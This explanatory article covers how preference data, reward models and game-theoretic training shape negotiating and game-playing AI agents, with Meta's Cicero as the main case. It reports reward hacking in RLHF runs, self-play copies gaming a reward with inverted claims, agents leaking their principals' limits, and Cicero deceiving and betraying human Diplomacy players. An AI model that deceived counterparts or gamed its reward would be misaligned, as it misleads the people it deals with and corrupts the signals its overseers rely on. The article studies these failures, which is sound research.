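# Preference data and training signals for AI systems that interact with each other

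## How one assistant is trained on human comparisons, and what interaction adds

Preference data records which of two or more outputs a rater, either a person or another model, judged better. Developers use it to train language models, the programs behind chat assistants, for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as clarity or safety. A training signal is the number or comparison that training pushes a model to improve on. It can come from preference data, the rules of a game, or the profit on a sale.

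These methods were developed for a single situation, in which one user asks, one assistant answers, and a rater judges the answer. Language models now also work as agents that buy, schedule and bargain for a person or organisation (the agent's principal), and they deal with other agents doing the same for someone else. A training signal that works well for answers to questions may work poorly for moves in a negotiation. Researchers have proposed several replacements, including reinforcement learning that keeps the agent's behaviour close to human play and comparisons gathered from every party to a deal. Each proposal requires a choice about whose welfare the score should count: the user's, the other party's, that of everyone involved in the interaction, or that of people outside it.

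### The standard method

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps, following the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022. In the first step, developers take a model that can only continue a text and train it on questions with good answers (about 10,000 in OpenAI's recipe) until it can answer questions too.

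Developers then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two replies to a prompt and a rater marks the better one. They ask for a choice because people and models find it far easier to tell a good reply from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen reply may still be incorrect, since the rater only has to judge it better than the other.

Reinforcement learning will need a score for every reply the model tries out, many more than raters could read, so developers train a second model on the comparisons. This reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, a prediction of how raters would score the reply. A formula by Bradley and Terry, from 1952, links two such numbers to a choice. If reply A has reward a and reply B has reward b, then

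P(rater prefers A to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. With rewards of 2 and 1, the first reply should win about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts, so a reward means nothing as an absolute grade. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters really made come out as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reply the rater chose. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the reply with reward 2, and 1.31 if the rater picked the other.

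In the last step the assistant learns from the reward model. Its policy, the rule that gives each possible reply a probability, produces replies to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this tends to go wrong, since the reward model only approximates the raters and a policy can find replies that score well without being good. In one set of training runs, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found replies that frequently began with "Okay". Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a single reply, the quantity to maximise is

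reward − β × ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting model)

and β sets the price of drift. If training has made some reply ten times as likely as it was, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23.

Each training episode consists of one prompt, one reply and one score. The prompts come from a fixed collection, and the reply, as Lambert puts it, "does not define the next prompt".

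### How developers collect comparisons now

Raters seldom just choose A or B. Lambert describes five-point scales, which run from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and eight-point scales, which don't allow ties. Developers often reduce these ratings to a plain win or loss before training the reward model. Lambert says even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks. Many teams use a model as the rater instead of people. Academic researchers have found that the resulting data performs comparably, though the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

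*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, is one of the largest open collections. It contains 40,476 comparisons between replies from 17 models, rated by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged the three closest ratings and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. Discarding such pairs makes sense when disagreement is noise, but much less when the raters have different interests. The average pair comes with three or four turns of earlier conversation, but raters judged only the last reply, so the data don't show what that reply might have led to.

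*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where a visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation with both. Visitors can react to single messages or vote for one of the two conversations as a whole. By 7 February 2026, the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes from unpaid visitors, with about 89% of the data in French. A vote on a whole conversation can reflect that it started well but became unhelpful, though the vote still comes from the one person both models were serving.

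### One sentence in a negotiation

Suppose an agent is buying a used bicycle. Its principal will pay at most 80, and the seller will accept 50 or more. Economists call these limits reservation prices. The buyer's agent could write "Would you take 55?" or "I can pay up to 80". A rater comparing the two may well prefer the second, because people usually want an assistant to be honest and clear. But the seller's agent, the counterpart, also reads the message and now asks for 80.

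The instructions in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, forbid the buyer's agent to reveal the reservation price and remind it that the counterpart can see the message. Agents without such a ban often reveal the limit, and telling them it is confidential does not always prevent this. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight (freely downloadable) models negotiate refunds, bills and sales for simulated principals. The models stated the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. In one episode, an internet company offered a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that anything below $145 would lead to a formal complaint, and the deal closed at $145.

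Liu also measured how such a sentence affects a negotiation. A simple rule-based negotiator captured 0.70 of the available surplus, on a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could reach. With one added sentence stating the limit, and no other change, it captured 0.00. Liu deliberately tested a worst case by scripting the counterpart to offer exactly the disclosed limit and refuse to move from it.

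A careful rater might see the trap, and developers can tell raters to look for it. The rater is then predicting the counterpart's answer, and that prediction goes into the preference data without anyone checking it against what the counterpart did.

### What the comparison leaves out

The effect of a buyer saying "I can pay up to 80" depends on the seller. If the seller exploits this information, the buyer pays 80 and gains nothing from the deal. If the seller replies "I can go down to 50", the two might quickly agree on a fair price of 65. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle over groceries and, in some trials, told one side the other's reservation price. Theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain, but it took less than half. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers got 58% to 70% of the available gain, because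 the informed side made concessions towards the uninformed side's ambitious offers. Stronger models released since that experiment may be better at using what they know. A fixed score for "I can pay up to 80" would therefore be wrong for at least some of these counterparts.

The harm also appears late. A seller's agent may need five more messages to bring the price up to 80, and by then the rater has already judged the reply. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that even with a single user, immediate judgments can mislead when a reply has delayed consequences. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the technical difficulty to standard algorithms, which expect a reward directly after each action, whereas the result of a long exchange is known only after many actions. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*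 (2024) proposed having raters compare entire conversations instead, though someone then has to work out how much each message contributed.

Adding turns does not solve this by itself. The training runs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* included conversations with a simulated patient in which the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward was the mean of the reward model's scores for the individual replies, so it did not assess where the conversation ended up. The policy exploited the same weaknesses as it had with one reply.

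The counterpart may also be learning. Lambert notes that the classical guarantees of reinforcement learning assume an environment whose behaviour does not change. A seller's agent that its developer retrains every month breaks that assumption. Developers already face a mild version of this problem, since comparisons between replies are more useful when the replies come from the model they are currently training. When two agents learn, the data can become outdated even if one's own model has not changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may still be unsafe among other self-driving cars. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyer and seller agents together for profit, the bargaining became aggressive, sellers came out ahead, and the two sides together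 gained less than untrained models had.

The two agents act for different people, so a rating depends on whose gains the rater counts. A price of 55 instead of 80 saves the buyer 25 and costs the seller 25. A rater who scores for the buyer will call that an improvement, and one who scores for the seller will call it a loss. A rater who adds up both sides' gains will rate the two prices equally, because the total is 30 at any price so long as they trade. None of these scores includes the effects on outsiders, who are affected by the interaction but neither take part in it nor have an agent there, such as the bicycle's rightful owner if it was stolen before the sale. The Bradley-Terry formula works equally well on any of these judgments, so the choice among them needs some other basis.

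In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind observe that most existing safety methods, including RLHF, grew out of work on a single powerful system. They consider markets in which agents trade with each other, so an agent may be dealing with an unvetted autonomous system instead of a trusted user. In that setting, they write, preference training "will likely require further adjustments", which they do not specify. Most of their detailed proposals concern the market around the agents, including verified identities, reputations, charges for harm to others, and deposits that a misbehaving agent forfeits. Such rules might contain a badly trained negotiator, but developers would still need to work out how to train a good one, and Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to be aligned individually as well.

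The *Singapore Consensus* states more bluntly that agents built on language models are "not currently trained to handle strategic multi-agent interactions" with competing or hostile agents. It adds that methods from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learning agents affect each other's rewards, have yet to reach the most advanced systems. Outsiders can hardly check this, because companies publish little about how they train their best models. Some evidence suggests that the gap matters even when all the agents serve the same principal. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) tested teams of Anthropic's Claude models and found that the good conduct a single model had learned in training did not automatically carry over to a team of the same models. This seems partly due to diffusion of responsibility, the habit of leaving a problem for somebody else.

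### Games, equilibria and self-play

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In a general-sum game, the total can grow or shrink. The bicycle sale is a general-sum game because both sides lose if the talks collapse, even though a change in price only moves money between them once they have decided to trade.

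An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. In a zero-sum game between two players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Equilibrium strategies in general-sum games don't have this guarantee. For example, driving on the left is dangerous where everyone else drives on the right.

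An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but they are all worse off if they all do it. A standard example is two fleets fishing the same lake. Each earns more this year by taking more fish, whatever the other does, but together they empty the lake.

Self-play is training in which a model interacts with copies or earlier versions of itself. It provides endless practice without a human partner, and it has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, which are both zero-sum games. In a general-sum game, a model that has only trained with itself may learn a convention that people don't share, such as driving on the left when they drive on the right.

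## Cicero: learning to negotiate while staying close to human play

In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in ordinary English. Its training signal was the final score of the game, minus a penalty for playing unlike a human. Reinforcement learning with such a penalty is called human-regularized training. Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of 2026, so its weaknesses are little evidence of what current models can do. The method is still worth studying because Meta hoped that an agent trained to stay close to human play would fit in with people, and outside researchers have since checked how far it did.

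### Diplomacy, and why self-play alone fails

In Diplomacy, seven players each lead a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of them supply centres, and a player who takes 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. A lone unit usually can't dislodge another, so an attack needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Players spend much of their talks asking for support and promising it, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

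Most games end before anyone has 18 centres. Cicero's games stopped after the game year 1908, and each player then got a share of the score in proportion to the square of their number of centres. A player with 10 centres facing three rivals with 8 each gets 100 / (100 + 3 × 64), or 34%, and each rival gets 22%. Because the shares always add up to 100%, two allies can both gain from a deal, but only at the expense of players who did not hear their conversation.

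The equilibrium guarantee behind self-play in chess does not extend to Diplomacy, where seven players need each other's help. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that even unlimited computing power would not fix this, because there may be many workable conventions for cooperating and people use only a few of them. For example, if agents invented a language through self-play, it would almost certainly not be English.

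The problem appears even in "no-press" Diplomacy, where players send no messages and can signal only through their moves. An earlier Meta agent, DORA, learned only from games against itself. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in the seven-player game with people. Three experts reviewed its games without knowing which agent had played them. One wrote that DORA did not seem to account for vindictiveness. Another complained that it attacked too many players at once, without considering that they would turn against it.

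Starting self-play from a policy that imitates people helps only a little, because the policy then moves away from human play as it trains. Imitation alone predicts what people will do fairly well but plays worse than the people it copies, in chess and Go as well as in Diplomacy.

### piKL: a price on unusual moves

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two approaches in an algorithm called piKL. They first train a policy to imitate human games, which they call the anchor. Each player in the calculation then maximises

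expected value − λ × (distance from the anchor)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / human probability) over the moves that the new policy picks. This has the same form as the ordinary drift penalty in RLHF, with a model of human players in place of the developer's starting model. The policy that strikes the best balance follows a short rule:

probability of a move ∝ human probability × exp(value / λ)

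Suppose people choose the first of two moves 90% of the time and the second 10%, though the first is worth 0 and the second 1. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e^0, or 0.9, and 0.1 × e^1, or about 0.27, which gives probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23. With λ = 0.2, the second weight becomes 0.1 × e^5, or about 14.8, and the probabilities are about 0.06 and 0.94. Lowering λ therefore shifts the policy away from human habits and toward the higher-value move.

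The policy settles on a mixture because its total, the reward minus the penalty, is higher than that of either extreme. At λ = 1, copying people exactly has a total of 0.10, with no penalty. Always playing the better move has a reward of 1 and a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30, for a total of −1.30. The mixture has a total of 0.16. At λ = 0.2, always playing the better move has a total of 0.54, and the mixture's is only slightly higher, at 0.55.

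In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other players do at the same moment. piKL therefore runs many rounds of calculation before each turn. In each round, every simulated player applies the rule, using the average value each move would have had against the others' choices in earlier rounds. The final policy is the average over the rounds. Jacob and colleagues prove that the players reach an equilibrium in which each does as well as it can, given the others' policies and the penalty for departing from human play. They also prove an upper limit, proportional to 1/λ, on the distance from the anchor.

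A driving example shows that the anchor can select a human convention, but only if the penalty is strong enough. Two drivers each earn 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 if they don't, and the human policy drives on the right 90% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the rule leaves only one equilibrium, in which both drive on the right more than 99% of the time. With λ = 0.1, a second equilibrium appears in which both almost always drive on the left, because the gain from matching each other outweighs the penalty.

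Jacob and colleagues used 226 human games of no-press Diplomacy to measure how often an agent's most likely order matched the one a person gave. With the penalty weight λ set to 0.1, piKL matched human orders about as often as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With a lighter penalty, λ = 0.001, it beat the same search method without a penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in accuracy at predicting human orders. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders, and a related agent whose self-play began from human games predicted 37.8%.

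The gain in strength was modest against more varied opponents. In a pool of eight agents, piKL averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best search without a penalty and 7.9% for pure imitation.

### Diplodocus: predicting people without playing quite like them

People differ in how closely they follow common habits, and a single λ cannot express that. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues therefore replaced it with a probability distribution over several values and called the variant DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In every round of the calculation, each simulated player draws a λ at random from this distribution. The lower the λ, the more the player favors the best move over human habits. If λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2 in the two-move example, the predicted chance of the better move is the average of 0.23 and 0.94, or about 0.59.

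The agent uses the whole distribution of λ values to predict the other players, but it chooses its own moves with a low λ. In the main experiments, it made predictions using four values from 0.0001 to 0.1, and after the first turn it played at 0.0001. The method is therefore human-like mainly in how the agent models other people, since the agent itself departs from human habits whenever it expects to gain from it.

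The self-play version, RL-DiL-piKL, applies the same calculation to practice games:

1. A neural network proposes plausible moves for all seven players.
2. DiL-piKL works out how likely each player is to choose each move, and the players draw their moves from the result.
3. One network learns to propose moves that fit these policies, and another learns to estimate each player's final score from the position.
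4. The improved networks play the next games, while the human anchor stays fixed.

Because the anchor never changes, it keeps pulling later versions back towards human play. The estimated scores also come to reflect how well each player will do if everyone continues in a strong but human-like way.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained two agents like this, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, named for the larger and smaller λ values in their training. They held a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid participants by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion. The table ranks the agents by Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents, among the 43 participants with at least five games.

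| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor, larger λ | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human anchor, smaller λ | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a fixed imitation of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

An even share would be 14.3%. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players or clearly beats BRBot. The methods differ more clearly in games against a pool of other programs, where the two Diplodocus agents averaged 28% and 29%, BRBot averaged 18%, and an agent that started from human play but trained without a penalty averaged 15%.

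All three experts said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent, but they disagreed about which one. One picked Diplodocus-Low and said that Diplodocus-High seemed "very much in it for itself". Another found Diplodocus-Low poor at cooperating. Both agents had learned from the same human games, so agents anchored to human play can evidently still behave quite differently as allies.

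### Cicero: tying messages to moves

For the full game with messages, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues obtained records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Players exchanged a total of 12,901,662 messages in 40,408 of these games.

A model that simply imitates these records is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives an example in which England has an army to transport. The imitation model first assigned a probability of about 94% to England sending it to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium, although England had made no such agreement, and the model assigned 85% to Belgium. In the human records, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat them as evidence of one.

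Cicero therefore plans its moves separately and uses the language model to put the plan into words. The link between the two is an "intent", a set of planned moves for a message's sender and recipient. The human records contain no intents, so the researchers had another model infer them from each conversation. They defined the intent of a message as the moves the two players would most likely make if they said nothing more.

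Lies would have made these labels inaccurate, because a liar's moves don't match the message. The researchers looked for turns that would be likely to prompt a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and left the most suspicious 5% out of the labelling model's training data. They also added an artificial exchange to the end of each conversation, in which both players confirm their orders. In a test on 194 messages, the inferred intents included the moves mentioned in the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

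The dialogue model then learned to write the human message that went with each intent. During a game, Cicero works in the other direction:

1. For each other player, it predicts moves with DiL-piKL, using an anchor that takes their conversation into account.
2. It chooses its own move as the best response to those predictions, with a small bonus for moves that fit what it has said.
3. Among the moves the recipient might plausibly make, it selects the one that would help Cicero most.
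4. The dialogue model turns the two sets of moves into a message. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, for instance, it might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. It judges other players' promises through this planning, without a separate lie detector. If keeping a promise would be a bad move for the player who made it, piKL lowers the predicted chance that they will keep it.

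Experts judged unfiltered messages for 126 game situations. They found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a dialogue model that saw neither intents nor the state of the board. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as notably high in quality, compared with 21% for the other model.

Several filters then checked each draft. Sixteen classifiers, trained on human messages and on corrupted copies (with place names swapped, for example), screened for nonsense. They caught 83% of the nonsense in a small test and rejected about 53% of drafts in live games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned move look less likely. A third estimated how each draft would change the recipient's behaviour and, as a result, Cicero's expected score. When eight drafts differed enough on this measure, which the researchers expected about 15% of the time, Cicero discarded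 the worst three. This last filter was meant to keep Cicero from revealing an attack to the victim.

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The website tells users in general terms that it takes part in AI research, but the opponents did not know they were playing an AI until the research ended. The researchers expected that identifying Cicero would change how people treated it.

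### What people supplied, and whose score counted

People supplied the positions, orders and messages from their own games. They did not judge which of Cicero's messages were better, and Meta did not train a reward model on their preferences. Experts labeled about 3,300 messages as sensible or not, but the researchers used those labels only to tune and test the nonsense filters. Experts also wrote some sample opening messages and judged smaller sets of examples.

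The game's rules set the score. In self-play, each of the seven simulated players tried to maximise its own expected share of the final score, subject to the penalty for unusual play. In live games, Cicero tried to maximise only its own share. It gave weight to a partner's gain only because that gain made the partner more likely to cooperate. Cicero treated the players whom an alliance attacked only as opponents whose moves it had to predict.

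This is much simpler than asking raters whose welfare to count, and it suits a game in which everyone has agreed to compete. It also means that any honesty or fairness in Cicero's conduct had to come from the human anchor, the way the researchers tied messages to plans, or the advantages of being a reliable ally.

### Did human norms come with human play?

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had controlled the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, and his colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that uses Cicero as one of its examples. Courthouse News quotes Park as saying his team found many cases of Cicero systematically deceiving human players. Today in the Markets recounts one case in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then suggested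 that Germany attack England.

The two sides use different standards of honesty. Cicero's design tests a message against the plan at the moment of sending. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which does not require a plan to lie. Both messages in the French example could have passed Cicero's test, because an intent covers only the sender and one recipient. The message to England concerned the moves of France and England, and the one to Germany concerned those of France and Germany. England would still have formed a false belief about its position.

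Cicero can also make a sincere promise and abandon it a minute later, because it replans after every new message. Under the published settings, the promise then has little effect on its choice of move. When Cicero picks its final move, it adds 0.003 × ln(human probability of the move) to the move's expected score. Suppose that, after a given conversation, people would be 100 times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. Keeping it then earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, so Cicero will break the promise for any gain above about 1.4 percentage points of the final score.

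Cicero's calculations also take little account of the lasting damage a betrayal can do, because the network that estimates future scores receives the board and recent moves but none of the conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the course of a game, and report that it sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. They do not discuss the cases Park's team later described, and *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this omission.

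*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero was less honest than people are in the same game, which the evidence above does not show. It used 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The people knew that they would face an AI. They entered their planned moves before the talks began, and marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies. A program extracted the promised moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders.

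By this measure, Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages. People did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. The comparison is rough because only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and the program could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance, the kind of conduct Park's team objected to. Still, it does not support the idea that Cicero deceived more than human players do. It also suggests that a stronger human anchor would not necessarily have made Cicero more honest, since the people it would have copied broke more promises.

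The human players, however, took 14.4% of Cicero's messages for lies, against 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicion is weak evidence of actual lying, because they were poor at spotting lies. They identified only five of the 45 deliberate lies they told each other. They told Cicero 273 deliberate lies, although they sent it only a little more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero more readily than to each other because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

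Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, yet it was less persuasive than the people it beat. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a move that was not in their original plan. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's suggestions to each other.

To find out how much communication contributed to Cicero's strength, the same team ran 180 games among copies of it. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages therefore made little difference, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's victories come from its tactics.

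Meta's own simulations complicate that conclusion. Against six agents that imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without them. But the *Supplementary Materials* note that these imitators were easily won over by the number of messages, regardless of their content. Real people are presumably harder to sway than the imitators but easier to sway than the copies of Cicero, which were unmoved. A better test would put a silent Cicero in games where people talk to each other, which neither set of simulations did.

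A more direct measure of cooperation in the league games is how often one player's unit supported another player's move and that player actually made the move. This happened 2.6 times per game for Cicero and 3.5 times for its human opponents. The orders Cicero had planned before talking to anyone would have achieved 2.1 per game, and those of the silent agent Diplodocus-High 1.6. Conversation therefore helped Cicero coordinate, though it still did so less often than the human players.

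On this evidence, staying close to human play gave Cicero conventions that people could recognise, such as their language, openings and ways of signalling support. It did not make Cicero's choices depend on an ally's result, or depend much on its own promises. Where Cicero was more reliable than people, the more likely cause is that the researchers had it generate each message from a real plan. A developer who wants an agent to keep agreements would have to build that into the training signal or the design, because an agent will not learn this from human records of a game full of betrayal.

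### The method in 2025 and 2026

The penalty is the part of this work in everyday use. RLHF applies it to chat assistants as a drift penalty, which keeps an assistant close to its developer's starting model. This keeps the assistant close to the way people bargain only if the starting model already bargained like a person.

Cicero's fuller method, which uses several learning players and an anchor built from human interactions, is a form of multi-agent reinforcement learning. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, this kind of training has not yet reached the most advanced systems. Companies publish so little that outsiders cannot tell whether any commercial negotiating agent has a human anchor like Cicero's.

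Such an agent would need the kind of data that Diplomacy players produced by playing: millions of messages, along with the moves that followed and the final results. Businesses rarely publish their negotiations in that form. A developer without such records can still calculate what a deal was worth to each side and train on that.

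## Negotiators trained on the value of the deal

A program can score a negotiation from its result if it is given the value of every possible agreement to each side. No rater has to judge the messages, and nobody has to predict the counterpart's reactions, because the negotiation already includes them. Researchers have trained language models this way on a game with a points table and, in 2026, on simulated sales, job offers and contracts. The 2026 studies all reward only one side's gains.

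### Deal or No Deal

Lewis and colleagues introduced the game Deal or No Deal in 2017. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private list of what each item is worth to them, and all the items together are worth 10 points to each player. The players exchange messages and then separately submit the items they claim. If the two claims add up exactly to the full set of items, each player scores the value of their own items. Otherwise both score zero.

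Suppose the pool holds three books, two hats and a ball. Ann values each book and hat at 2 points and the ball at 0. Ben values each book and hat at 1 point and the ball at 5. If Ann takes the books and hats and Ben takes the ball, she scores 10 and he scores 5. To find this split, they have to discover that only Ben wants the ball.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied whose points count. Each player's reward was

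own points + λ × the other player's points

With λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for their own points. With λ = 1, both receive the joint total. With λ = −1, one player's reward is always the other's loss. If Ann leaves the ball to Ben, her reward is 10 when λ is 0, 15 when it is 1, and 5 when it is −1. If she gets the entire pool, her reward is 10 in every case, so taking the ball, which is worth nothing to her, increases her reward only when λ is −1.

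### Imitating the better games

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already well behind GPT-4 at the time. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games against each other.
2. A program computes both players' rewards in every game, and the average.
3. It keeps a player's record of a game if that player's reward was above average.
4. The model trains to imitate the records it kept, and the next round begins.

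Because the reward applies to the whole game, the model learns to imitate all its output from a good game, including mistakes. About 60 online workers, who earned a bonus for each point, then played against the model at different stages of training.

| Reward | Partner | Mean score, before and after | Agreements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Copy of itself | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% |
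| Own points | People | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Joint points | Copy of itself | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Joint points | People | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |

Scores rose 14-fold and 17-fold in self-play, and 6-fold and 2.5-fold with people. The agreement rates come from the tenth round. The joint score peaked at 11.6, after which results with people began to fall.

The multiples are large mainly because GPT-3.5 started out so badly. It usually scored zero because it invented items or submitted claims that contradicted what it had just agreed. Training taught it to finish the game. In the own-points games with people, later rounds of training correlated with higher scores (0.29), but the correlation disappeared (−0.04) when Liao and colleagues excluded games without an agreement. Even after training, only 49% of own-points games with people, and 38% in the joint version, ended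 in a split that nobody could have improved for one player without hurting the other. Training GPT-3.5 on 300 games between people, with no self-play, was a much shorter process and worked about as well, raising its own-points score with people from 0.7 to 4.8.

It also made little difference whether the copies were rewarded for their own points or for the joint total. Two copies trained on their own points averaged 5.8 each, or 11.6 together, and two trained on the joint total reached 12.1. The best possible average is 15. When most of the loss comes from failed talks, players trained on either reward mainly need to learn to reach a deal.

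### Why self-play's guarantee stops at zero-sum games

Theory gives a reason to trust self-play in two-player zero-sum games. If training brings two copies of an agent to an equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Another opponent that replaces one copy therefore cannot do better than that copy did. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the remaining copy's average result against any opponent is at least as good as its average result against itself.

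The last step fails if both sides can lose at once. Two copies might each learn to submit the items the other player should receive. Their claims add up to the pool, so they agree every time, and neither would gain by switching alone. But if one of them plays a person who submits the items she wants for herself, their claims won't add up to the pool, and both will score zero. The copies are in equilibrium, but their results with each other don't predict their results with her.

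Liao and colleagues' model learned this habit, though in the strict contest, where the guarantee does apply. So few contest games ended with a positive reward that the researchers also kept games with an agreement and a reward of zero. Copies of the model then became good at agreeing with each other by submitting inverted claims. In early trials with people, about 95% of games ended without an agreement, and the model did not improve against GPT-4 either.

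This does not refute the theorem, which assumes enough capacity and computing power to reach an equilibrium. The guarantee is also worth very little in this contest. A player who always claims the entire pool gets either everything or, if the claims don't match, zero. The guaranteed minimum is therefore zero, which an agent that never reaches a deal already achieves.

The own-points and joint-points games have no such guarantee, yet the skills the model learned in them carried over to play with people. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to its own habits, and that a model trained on text by many people already resembles a varied group of partners. That starting point may have had some of the same effect as Cicero's penalty for unusual play. The experiment shows that self-play can help a language model in a game with shared interests.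 However, the model mostly learned to follow the rules, so the experiment does not show that self-play finds good bargaining strategies in such a game. It also does not show whether the benefit would last through a hundred rounds.

### A buyer that learned to open low

A developer can prevent copies of a model from forming private conventions by training one side against a counterpart that does not learn. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer based on Qwen3, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, against a seller that was a fixed copy of the same model. They used 802 products from Amazon listings for training and 128 for testing, each with a budget for the buyer and a cost for the seller. A program blocked any seller reply that went below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the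 seller mistakenly accepting a loss.

If the two sides agreed on a price, the buyer's reward was

(budget − price) / |budget − cost|

For the bicycle buyer with a limit of 80 and a seller with a limit of 50, a price of 55 gives the buyer a reward of 25/30, or 0.83. A price of 65 gives 0.5, and a price of 80 or no agreement gives 0. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the negotiation ended with a reward of −1. In some cases the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the right result was no deal.

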